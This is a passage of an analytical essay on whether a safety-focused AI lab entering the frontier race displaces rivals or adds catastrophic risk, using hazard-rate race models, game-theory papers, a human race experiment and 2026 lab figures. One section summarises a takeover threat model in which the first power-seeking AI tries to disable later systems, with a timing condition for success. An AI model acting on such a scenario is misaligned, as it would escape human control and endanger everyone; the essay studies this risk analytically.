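Chips can also do some of the researchers' work. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If AI does a growing share of research at every lab, a rival that takes over a closed lab's chips can use some of them to run more AI researchers, and needs to hire fewer human ones.

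Ideas differ from people and chips because any number of labs can use the same idea at once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, a huge advance. Google's researchers published the design in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it without limiting Google's own use of it.

This makes *d* hard to apply to ideas. A lab that uses a technique doesn't stop others from using it, so *d* is 0 if it measures who can use the technique. If the lab publishes its discovery, rivals can do more, and *d* is negative. Yet if another lab would have made the discovery a month later, the first lab has hardly changed anything. For ideas, it is more useful to ask how much later someone else would have made the discovery.

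Labs think their knowledge could help their rivals. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic apparently believed it had useful knowledge that at least some competitors lacked, though they might eventually have found it out for themselves.

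How much such knowledge matters became clearer in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing power) had dominated the growth of models' capabilities in recent years. He reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. A commenter in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, guessed that it took about 3 × 10²⁶.

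Kaplan illustrated the point with three versions of Claude Sonnet. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning in the second stage. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not publish which new algorithms each model used or how much each one helped. So outsiders can't tell how many of these methods OpenAI and Google already have.

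Better methods also help developers that are behind. Epoch AI estimates that a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in a year with about 1.7 × 10²⁵. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025, estimates a yearly improvement of 16 to 60 times, which would bring the requirement below 10²⁵. This estimate is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power, so it describes what the most efficient developers can do, and others may be much slower.

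This makes a lab's share of the world's chips weaker evidence of its share of progress, though chips still matter. Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and labs need it to test their ideas. But if Anthropic closed and Google took over its data centres, Google would gain a great deal of computing power and none of Anthropic's unpublished methods. A rival that hired a few dozen of the right researchers might learn those methods within weeks, and could then use them on all the chips it already had.

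## A chance of building the first dangerous system

Revenue, places and chips matter in this dispute mainly because they may affect who builds a dangerous AI system, and when. One can instead define the slot directly as a lab's chance of building the first AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A safety-focused lab then does good by building that system first in some of the cases where a less careful developer would otherwise have done so.

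If somebody will eventually build such a system, the labs' chances of being first sum to one. A new lab's chance must come out of the other labs' chances, even if it doesn't slow them down, so *d* is 1 by arithmetic. Whether the new lab makes the world safer depends on several other things, which a simple model of a race helps to separate.

### A race with constant hazard rates

In this model each lab has a constant hazard rate, which is its chance per unit of time of building the system, given that nobody has built it yet. Hazards add up over time and across labs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses hazard rates to describe catastrophes, converts a total hazard of *H* into a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A lab working alone with a hazard rate of 0.10 a year therefore has a 9.5% chance of succeeding in the first year and, if it fails, a 9.5% chance in the second.

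Write λᵢ for the hazard rate of lab *i* and Σλ for the sum of all the labs' rates. Then

chance that lab *i* is first = λᵢ/Σλ

average wait for the first system = 1/Σλ

The first formula holds because, at any moment, a lab's chance of finishing is proportional to its hazard rate. The second means that every new lab shortens the wait unless the others slow down.

Economists developed this model to study patents. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) imagined identical companies racing to make the same invention. Each pays once, at the start, for a hazard rate, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed how the companies pay, which reversed one of Loury's main results.

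Now suppose two AI labs, A and B, each have a hazard rate of 0.10 a year and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if they are first. The average wait is 5 years and the risk is 30%. A safety-focused lab, S, then enters. It is as fast as the others, but has only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first. Each lab now comes first a third of the time, so the risk falls to (30% + 30% + 10%)/3, or 23.3%. The average wait falls to 3.3 years.

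A and B are exactly as fast as before, so S's 0.10 a year is purely an addition, and *d* is 0 when measured in hazard rates. But *d* is 1 when measured in chances of being first, because S's one-third chance came entirely from A and B.

Even the first of these figures is 1 only if there is no time limit. The next table includes only what happens before a deadline.

| Period | *d* in chances of being first | Risk of catastrophe without S | Risk of catastrophe with S |
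|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.10 | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| First 5 years | 0.44 | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| First 20 years | 0.95 | 29.5% | 23.3% |
| No limit | 1 | 30% | 23.3% |

In the second row, A and B have a 63.2% chance between them of building the system within five years if S is absent. With S, the chance that one of them is first within that time is 51.8%, and the chance that S is first is 25.9%. S therefore lowers A and B's combined chance by 11.4 points, and dividing that by S's 25.9 gives a *d* of 0.44. Most of S's chance comes from cases in which nobody would otherwise have built the system by then.

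On these numbers, S makes a catastrophe more likely for about the first three and a half years and less likely after that. Someone who expects governments to stop the race within three years should oppose S, and someone who expects the race to run to its end should welcome it, even if the two agree about how careful each lab is.

The model also leaves out any harm from haste itself. S's entry shortens the world's preparation time by 20 months on average. If the lost time adds more than 6.7 percentage points to every lab's risk, it outweighs the gain from having a careful competitor. That would happen if each extra year of preparation reduced the risk by more than 4 points.

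A year of safety research might well lower the risk by four points. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that it cuts the hazard of catastrophe at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds, which would reduce a lab's risk from 30% to about 12%. But Gan chose the rate to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. Four points a year would be easy to achieve if safety research works as well as Gan assumes, but hard if researchers can learn little until they have the dangerous system in front of them.

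### The first system or every system

So far the race has ended as soon as one lab finished. This makes sense if the first system either causes a catastrophe or somehow makes the later ones harmless. If it does neither, A and B will carry on after S has finished, and their systems will be as dangerous as they would have been without S.

The table below compares the two assumptions. In the last column, every lab eventually builds a dangerous system and each system is an independent danger. Lab C is as fast as A and B and has the same 30% risk.

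| Labs | Average wait for the first system | Risk if only the first system matters | Risk if every system matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 years | 30% | 51% |
| A, B and S | 3.3 years | 23.3% | 55.9% |
| A, B and C | 3.3 years | 30% | 65.7% |

If every system matters, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 70% × 70%, or 49%, with A and B alone. Adding S multiplies this by 90%, so the risk rises from 51% to 55.9%. Even a lab with a 1% risk adds a little, so joining this kind of race can lower the risk only if it changes what the other labs do.

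If S takes C's place instead, the risk falls from 30% to 23.3% when only the first system matters, and from 65.7% to 55.9% when they all do, while the wait stays the same. So a defender who can show that S kept out an equally fast and less careful lab doesn't need to settle which assumption is right. Otherwise, the defender has to argue that only the first system matters.

Treating each system as an independent danger may overstate the risk of adding labs. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, assume that the risks of two companies' systems are correlated because AI developers use similar methods. In the extreme case, A's and B's systems would be dangerous for the same reason or not at all, and the two together would be no riskier than one. The risk would then be 30% with or without S, as long as S's system could fail only when theirs did.

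Alternatively, one safe system might protect people from the dangerous ones. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask readers to imagine that each advanced AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. They think a world with many such systems would probably be better than a world with one, because about a tenth of the many would share our values, though they admit that people could become casualties of a war between the systems. If a single safe system were enough to prevent catastrophe, the risk with only A and B would be 30% × 30%, or 9%, and adding S would cut it to 0.9%. The same lab therefore adds 4.9 points to the risk, adds nothing, or removes nine-tenths of it, depending on how several powerful AI systems would affect each other, which nobody has observed.

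Constant hazard rates also overstate the gap between labs. If A, B and S kept their hazard rates after one of them finished, the second system would arrive five years after the first on average. But in August 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about three weeks apart on Epoch AI's index. The labs use similar chips, hire from each other and copy each other's ideas, so they tend to advance together. A lab that finished first would probably have weeks or months to use its lead, unless AI progress suddenly became much faster.

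### How rivals respond to a new lab

A and B might not keep their old hazard rates after S enters. In Loury's model, a company responds to more rivals by investing less, because the same money now buys a smaller chance of winning. The invention still arrives sooner, since the additional companies more than make up for the cuts. Lee and Wilde assumed instead that companies pay for research until somebody wins, and in their model more rivals make each company invest more. With more rivals, a company expects the race to end sooner, so raising its rate of spending adds less to its total cost.

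AI labs sign contracts for data centres years in advance, and pay salaries and electricity bills as they go. If A and B each slowed to 0.08 a year when S entered, *d*, measured in hazard rates, would be 0.4, the average wait would be 3.8 years, and the risk (if only the first system matters) would be 22.3%. If they each sped up to 0.12, *d* would be −0.4, the wait would be 2.9 years, and the risk would be 24.1%. The wait is shorter than 5 years in both cases.

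Rivals may also respond by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and it does so with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

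The teams also dislike losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams don't know how able anyone is, including themselves. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victories are more likely to end in disaster. With *n* equal teams, it wins only 1/*n* of the time. The more teams there are, the less often a team suffers from its own recklessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. The teams end up with a risk of

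1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if that is negative. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own ability, and teams that know everyone's. The next table gives the results of their formulas for all three cases when *e* is 0.5. When *μ* is 1, the largest possible advantage in ability equals what a team gains by dropping every precaution. When *μ* is 6, it is six times that gain.

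| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 6 | Five teams, *μ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one. Frontier labs publish scores and study each other's models closely, so they are probably closer to the last row.

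These figures support the critics of new labs, but they come from a model in which all teams want the same things. No team in the model is like S, which is more careful than its rivals would be in the same position. The model also leaves out timing, so an extra team can't make the AI arrive sooner, and all the harm comes from teams cutting corners on safety.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about numbers. In Polborn's model, all the players develop the technology and compete with it, and each decides how much to restrain its own version. A catastrophe strikes everyone if the least restrained version passes some unknown threshold. Two competitors are the worst case, and further competitors make everyone more careful. (A single developer would be safer still.)

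The two models reach different results because they assume different things about when a team suffers from its own recklessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it suffers only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. In Polborn's, a reckless player can destroy everyone whether or not it wins. Adding rivals doesn't reduce the danger it creates for itself, but does make being slightly less careful less likely to change who wins. By Polborn's formula, a third player makes the others more careful as long as the most eager player values winning less than avoiding the catastrophe.

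In Polborn's model, all the players also end up with the same level of restraint, which the most reckless one sets. If A is already taking a large risk, S can't reduce the danger by holding back, because the danger depends only on the least restrained system. Holding back would only make S less likely to win, so it relaxes its precautions to match A's, even if it fears a catastrophe much more than A does. A lab can avoid this outcome if it doesn't care about winning, or if its own precautions make some difference to the total risk, as they would if the labs' systems failed for different reasons.

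Gan models labs that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one lab ruins them all, and considers two ways danger might depend on the number of labs. If new labs leave the industry's total hazard at a given pace unchanged, each lab causes a smaller share of it and races harder. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, each may race less hard, which is close to Polborn's result. But more labs then mean more sources of danger, and the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

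Gan also considers how long the race would last, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, which supplies Gan's starting figures, three competing labs take 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan then uses a model to calculate that a common limit on research would extend the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one lab keeps to the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls by much less.

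*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts money from safety to speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The assumption of a fixed pool fits a lab that draws its staff and chips from its rivals. So even if *d* is 1 for resources, a new lab may make the race faster and more dangerous.

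With enough companies in their model, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from building AGI. Dziuda explains, in an account from the UChicago Harris school of public policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is the replacement argument from a company's point of view, and in this model every company can make it at once.

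In the same model, a careful entrant might help. Companies respond to each other, so if one can convincingly commit to moving slowly, the others should slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters. A private lab with investors and customers would find it harder to convince its rivals that it will hold back.

### An experiment with human players

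These results all depend on assumptions about how competitors behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested behaviour directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the study, and matched them in pairs. Each person represented a company in a technological race and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round.

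Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The payments for each round were as follows:

| Your choice | If your rival chooses Safe | If your rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

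If both players always chose Safe, each could expect about 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, and they still chose it more than half the time in the riskier groups, at 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

The researchers predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people in the other groups behaved.

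The clearest other pattern they found was that players copied their rivals. In one of the simpler analyses, covering 2,888 decisions, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This suggests that a careful entrant could make its rivals more careful, and a reckless one could make them less so. But this is only a correlation, and each player's choices depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

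The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. In the simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though this could have been chance. In a more detailed analysis, players who were ahead played more safely after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. Their odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter with each extra step ahead, but this result was only just statistically significant, and not significant in another version of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

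Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what happens when a third player joins. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the losers and everyone else. People might be more careful if they could ruin others, or less careful if they expected their rivals to ruin them anyway.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to as many as five players, but the players were AI language models. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across the models tested. Some models recalled the rules well but made mistakes about the state of the race or the payoffs they should expect. Drawing conclusions about companies from these results would be unwise.

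### Whether it matters who is first

Being first may not matter very much. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that Edison, Ford and Gates got rich from electricity, cars and computers, but their countries did not come to dominate the world as a result, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country without them had only ordinary bombs. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a company two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI, just as a country behind in stealth technology had slightly worse planes.

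He allows two exceptions. The first is that if AI could destroy humanity once it reached some level, it would be good for a developer that knew how to make it safe to get there first. When he wrote, he thought this point was academic, because nobody knew how to make it safe. The second is a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. But everyone he knows who expects a fast takeoff also expects it to end in disaster, since nobody would have time to correct the AI between one version and the next. So he sees little reason to race, because second place is fine if progress is gradual and safety matters more than winning if it is sudden.

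Alexander doubted that a fast takeoff was likely while computing power limited progress. He wrote before GPT-5, when AI did little research of its own. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's estimate, so the feedback he doubted, in which AI speeds up AI research, has at least begun. But computing power still limits progress, and the leading labs have stayed close together so far.

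Others think the leader could take everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes the idea of an AI arms race, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning that a country only months behind might never catch up. Tan's model in *The Suicide Region* assumes that whoever comes second gets effectively nothing, because the leader keeps accelerating. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the rewards of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

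Choi and colleagues take a position in between. They list three advantages of moving first: user data improves the system, a better system helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it troublesome to switch. In their model, these advantages give the first company a larger share of the market without shutting out the second, but they can still make both companies release their systems too early.

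Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a more exact condition for the first system to shut out the rest. They assume that the first AI to seek power will try to disable any later ones. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. For example, if an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the second AI is 60 days behind, the first AI wins easily, because 30 is less than 63. If the second is only 15 days behind, it has its defences ready by day 18, and both survive.

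Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag between the first system and the next to shrink as more projects compete. A new frontier lab could therefore affect whether the first system determines the outcome, besides having its own chance of building it. With only OpenAI near the frontier, the first system might have had a lead of several months. With Anthropic three weeks behind, it would have less time to shut out the next one. They think a shorter lead makes the world safer, but if every system is an independent danger, a shorter lead makes the world less safe.

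If S, the careful lab, finishes first and Alexander is right that second place is nearly as good, A and B will soon have equally powerful systems. S will have reduced the risk only if it used its short lead to make their systems safer, to persuade them or their governments to stop, or to defend people against what they built. The replacement argument needs this bridge premise to connect being first with being safe. Anthropic evidently cares about its position, since a clause of its safety policy depends on whether it is in the lead, but a lab can't protect anyone with a lead unless it has some plan for using it.

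Katja Grace doubts that the labs are in an arms race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she compares them to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

A lab like S would reply that it checks its system more carefully, but every lab can believe this about itself. Suppose A, B and S each estimate their own risk at 10% and the others' at 30%. Each will calculate that its presence lowers the danger from 30% to 23.3%. If all three actually have a risk of 30%, S's entry leaves the danger at 30% and brings it 20 months closer.

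## One lab's entry measured each way

Suppose S, the careful lab from the race model, enters an industry where three labs already compete. A and B lead, and C is more than a year behind. S soon earns $30 billion a year, employs 500 researchers and has a model within six months of the best. The table compares this invented industry without S and with it. As before, *d* is what the other labs lose because of S, divided by what S holds.

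| What the slot means | Others without S | Others with S | S | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($bn a year) | 100 | 85 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Places in the top three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Labs within six months of the best | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Researchers | 4,000 | 3,600 | 500 | 0.8 |
| Chance of being first | 100% | 80% | 20% | 1 |
| Hazard rate (per year) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

S wins $15 billion of its revenue from the other labs and $15 billion from new customers. It takes third place from C, whose models are no worse than before. If S didn't exist, 400 of its researchers would work for A, B or C, and the other 100 would work outside frontier AI. A and B each have a hazard rate of 0.09 a year, and C has 0.02. S adds 0.05, so it has a one-in-five chance of building the first dangerous system, and the average wait for that system falls from five years to four.

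The last row assumes that A, B and C don't slow down when they lose a tenth of their researchers. That could be true if a shortage of chips was holding them back, but it is an extreme case. In Greenblatt's equation for research progress, a lab that loses a tenth of its researchers and keeps its chips slows down by 5.6%. If hazard rates fell in proportion, *d* in the last row would be about 0.23, far below the 0.8 for researchers.

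### How both sides can be right about S

A defender of S can argue that it takes its 20% chance of being first entirely from less careful labs. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if S is first and 30% if one of the others is. If only the first system matters, S lowers the total risk from 30% to 26%.

A critic can cite the hazard rates. No other lab has slowed down in response to S's entry, so the first dangerous system arrives a year sooner. If every lab eventually builds one and each poses an independent danger, S raises the total risk from 65.7% to 69.1%.

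Both have described S correctly. They disagree about whether later systems matter, but they may never discover this if they keep arguing about whether S replaces other labs.

A more casual defence, which leaves out risk, is that S has hardly sped anything up because four-fifths of its researchers would be at other frontier labs anyway. The premise is true of S, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because in the table the other labs are as fast as ever. An argument from researchers or revenue to danger needs bridge premises, and one that starts from revenue needs four.

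### From revenue to research spending

The first premise is that rivals spend less on research when S takes their sales. It fails if someone other than their customers pays for the research. Epoch AI compiled the accounts of two Chinese developers that sold shares to the public in January 2026. MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $142 million on computing power for research and development. Z.ai earned $27 million in the first half of that year and spent $183 million. A competitor that took all of Z.ai's customers would have removed money equal to about 15% of that spending, or more if the loss also frightened investors.

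OpenAI is a more relevant case because it is a frontier lab. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. If S had taken 15% of that revenue, as it does from its rivals in the table, OpenAI would have lost about $2 billion, or 6% of what it spent. Even if its investors had refused to make up the difference and it had cut all spending evenly, its research would have shrunk by 6%. The figure might be lower, since OpenAI would have had fewer customers to serve.

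Long contracts weaken the premise further in the short run. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure and must pay about 80% of this regardless of how much computing power it uses. A lab with contracts like these can't respond to a bad year by giving up most of its chips. Much of the money also goes to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic owes Google at least $111.1 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, so some of the revenue it takes from Google goes back to Google as rent.

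The premise is becoming more plausible, though, as labs cover more of their expenses with sales. Anthropic's revenue covered only about 36% of its operating expenses in 2025, by Almazora's figures. In the first half of 2026 its operating loss was $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so revenue covered about 96%. A lab in that position would have to cut spending or raise money if a rival took 15% of its customers.

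The defender must also count what S spends. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs publish how they divide their computing power. In their illustration, research on capabilities takes 66% of a lab's computing power normally and 20% when the lab is deliberately slowing down. If labs divided their revenue the same way, then by the earlier formula, *R*(*a* − *bd*), the field's spending on capabilities would rise by $9.9 billion with S and its rivals all at 66%, and fall by $3.9 billion with S at 20% and its rivals still at 66%.

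It is hard to tell which of these a real safety-focused lab resembles. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate covers only one week, and safety research may need people more than computing power, but it gives little support to the idea that money spent at a safety-focused lab mostly goes to safety.

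### From spending to capability

The next premise is that if S leaves its rivals with less to spend, their models will be worse. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods, some shared across the industry and some particular to one company. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. The best models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method contributed a factor of only 7.5.

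These findings support the premise when one lab has many times more computing power than another, but they support it much less when a rival loses 6% of its computing power. Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and found that ten times as much computing power raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.) Cutting computing power by 6% therefore lowers the log-odds by about 0.02, so a model that would have scored 50% scores 49.5% instead. On these figures, S could take 15% of OpenAI's sales and lower its test score by half a point.

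How a lab uses its chips can matter far more than that. Mertens and colleagues found that a single company can train one model more than 40 times as compute-efficiently as another. They calculated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from, a method that counts little of the compute used for reinforcement learning. That omission matters more for recent models. Like the three versions of Claude Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but had different capability scores (127 and 149). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

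A small loss of computing power could still do more damage than the regression suggests, because some methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a new design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A rival with fewer chips would then also gain less from its good ideas.

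S's own spending may also improve its rivals' models. OpenAI spends about ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax or Z.ai. Epoch AI points out that a frontier company has many plausible directions to explore and must pay for experiments to find out which ones work. Anyone who learns the results can skip the experiments that failed. If S makes some of those discoveries and they leak, *d* could be positive for research spending and negative for capability.

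### From capability to being first

The third premise is that when rivals have worse models, they are less likely to build a dangerous system first. This is hard to assess, partly because outsiders can't see the best models. The charts Kaplan published in December 2026 included three models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November. We therefore can't tell from a public ranking which lab is closest to a dangerous system, with or without S.

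Small leads in capability would not determine which lab finishes first, even if we could see them. Suppose two labs each have an expected finishing date, and the actual dates vary around these with a standard deviation of six months. If the variations are normal and independent, a lab that is three weeks ahead has a 53% chance of finishing first. A four-month lead raises this to 68%. Mantell and Stewart reported in June that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months since January 2026. Assuming independence probably understates the value of a lead, because labs that copy each other's ideas tend to speed up or slow down together. Even so, lowering a rival's test score by half a point is unlikely to change its chances much.

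S may even bring its rivals closer to finishing, a danger Anthropic cited when it removed evidence from METR's report. If S's discoveries leaked and raised the others' combined hazard rate from 0.20 to 0.22, *d* measured in hazard rates would be −0.4. S's own chance of being first would fall from 20% to 18.5%, and the average wait would fall to 3.7 years. Measured in chances of being first, *d* would still be 1.

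### From being first to total risk

The last premise is that the world is safer when careless labs are less likely to be first. For S, this requires that only the first system matters, that S is more careful than the other labs, and that building the first system sooner adds little risk. S brings the first system forward by a year, and if losing that year adds more than 4 percentage points to every lab's risk, the increase outweighs the fall from 30% to 26%.

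S could do good even when every system matters, if it made the other labs more careful. With A, B and C each at 30%, the total risk is 65.7% without S. If S's example cut each of their risks to 25%, the total with S would be 62.0%. The break-even point is 27.5%, so S would lower the total if it cut each rival's risk by a little more than 2.5 points. This defence doesn't depend on replacement, and it can succeed even when *d*, measured in hazard rates, is 0.

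Labs sometimes influence each other in this way. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well successive OpenAI models predict text after the first stage of training. He proposed that labs commit to limits based on such measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Two weeks later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but argued that the measure had serious drawbacks. One is that a limit on the first stage would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica explains, has alignment problems of its own.

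That exchange made two secretive companies more open, but it didn't slow either of them down. Competition can also work against a slowdown. Later in the month when Amodei called for one, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to compete with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Almazora notes. OpenAI's researchers could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic wanted everyone to slow down, or that it would keep up with them until everyone did.

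### Don't these things go together?

Someone might object that the different meanings of "slot" matter little in practice because the quantities they refer to rise and fall together. A lab with a lot of revenue can hire the best researchers and rent the most chips, so it tends to have the best models.

Labs with more computing power do tend to have better models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the three labs with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were OpenAI (equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips), Google DeepMind (1.6 million) and Anthropic (1.2 million). The same three had the best models in the autumn of 2026.

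But that correlation compares labs within one world, while *d* compares the same labs with and without S. Suppose, unlike in the table, that every lab employed exactly 20 researchers for each billion dollars of revenue, so that the correlation was perfect. S would have 600 researchers, and its rivals, which earn $85 billion, would have 1,700. Without S, its rivals would earn $100 billion. If they kept to the same ratio, they would employ 2,000 researchers, and *d* would be 0.5 for researchers as well as for revenue. If they hired everyone from S instead, they would employ 2,300, and *d* would be 1 for researchers. We can't tell which of these would happen by looking only at the world with S in it.

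The objection works only if the ratio between two quantities stays the same when S disappears. Economists have good evidence that a company can affect its rivals' sales and their technology in opposite directions. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, studied how American companies' research takes business from competitors but also gives other companies knowledge they can use. To distinguish the two effects, they measured how close companies were in technology and, separately, in the products they sold. They used changes in tax incentives for research to check that the knowledge caused the gains.

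The gains from shared knowledge were larger than the losses from business stealing. The total return to society from a company's research was at least twice the company's own return. An earlier version by Bloom and colleagues (2007), with data from 1980 to 2001, also found both effects in three high-technology industries. Frontier labs are unusually secretive and sell similar products, so the balance could be different for them. But the same mechanism would let S take A's customers while improving A's models, even though the labs with the most revenue also had the best models.

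A lab's chips, staff and customers can also go to different places. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which now runs Elon Musk's AI lab, rents some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic disappeared, SpaceX could immediately take back the chips Anthropic rents, but most of Anthropic's customers might prefer OpenAI, and its researchers could go anywhere. The chips might not go to a frontier lab, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is probably used for other things.

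### When one lab takes over another

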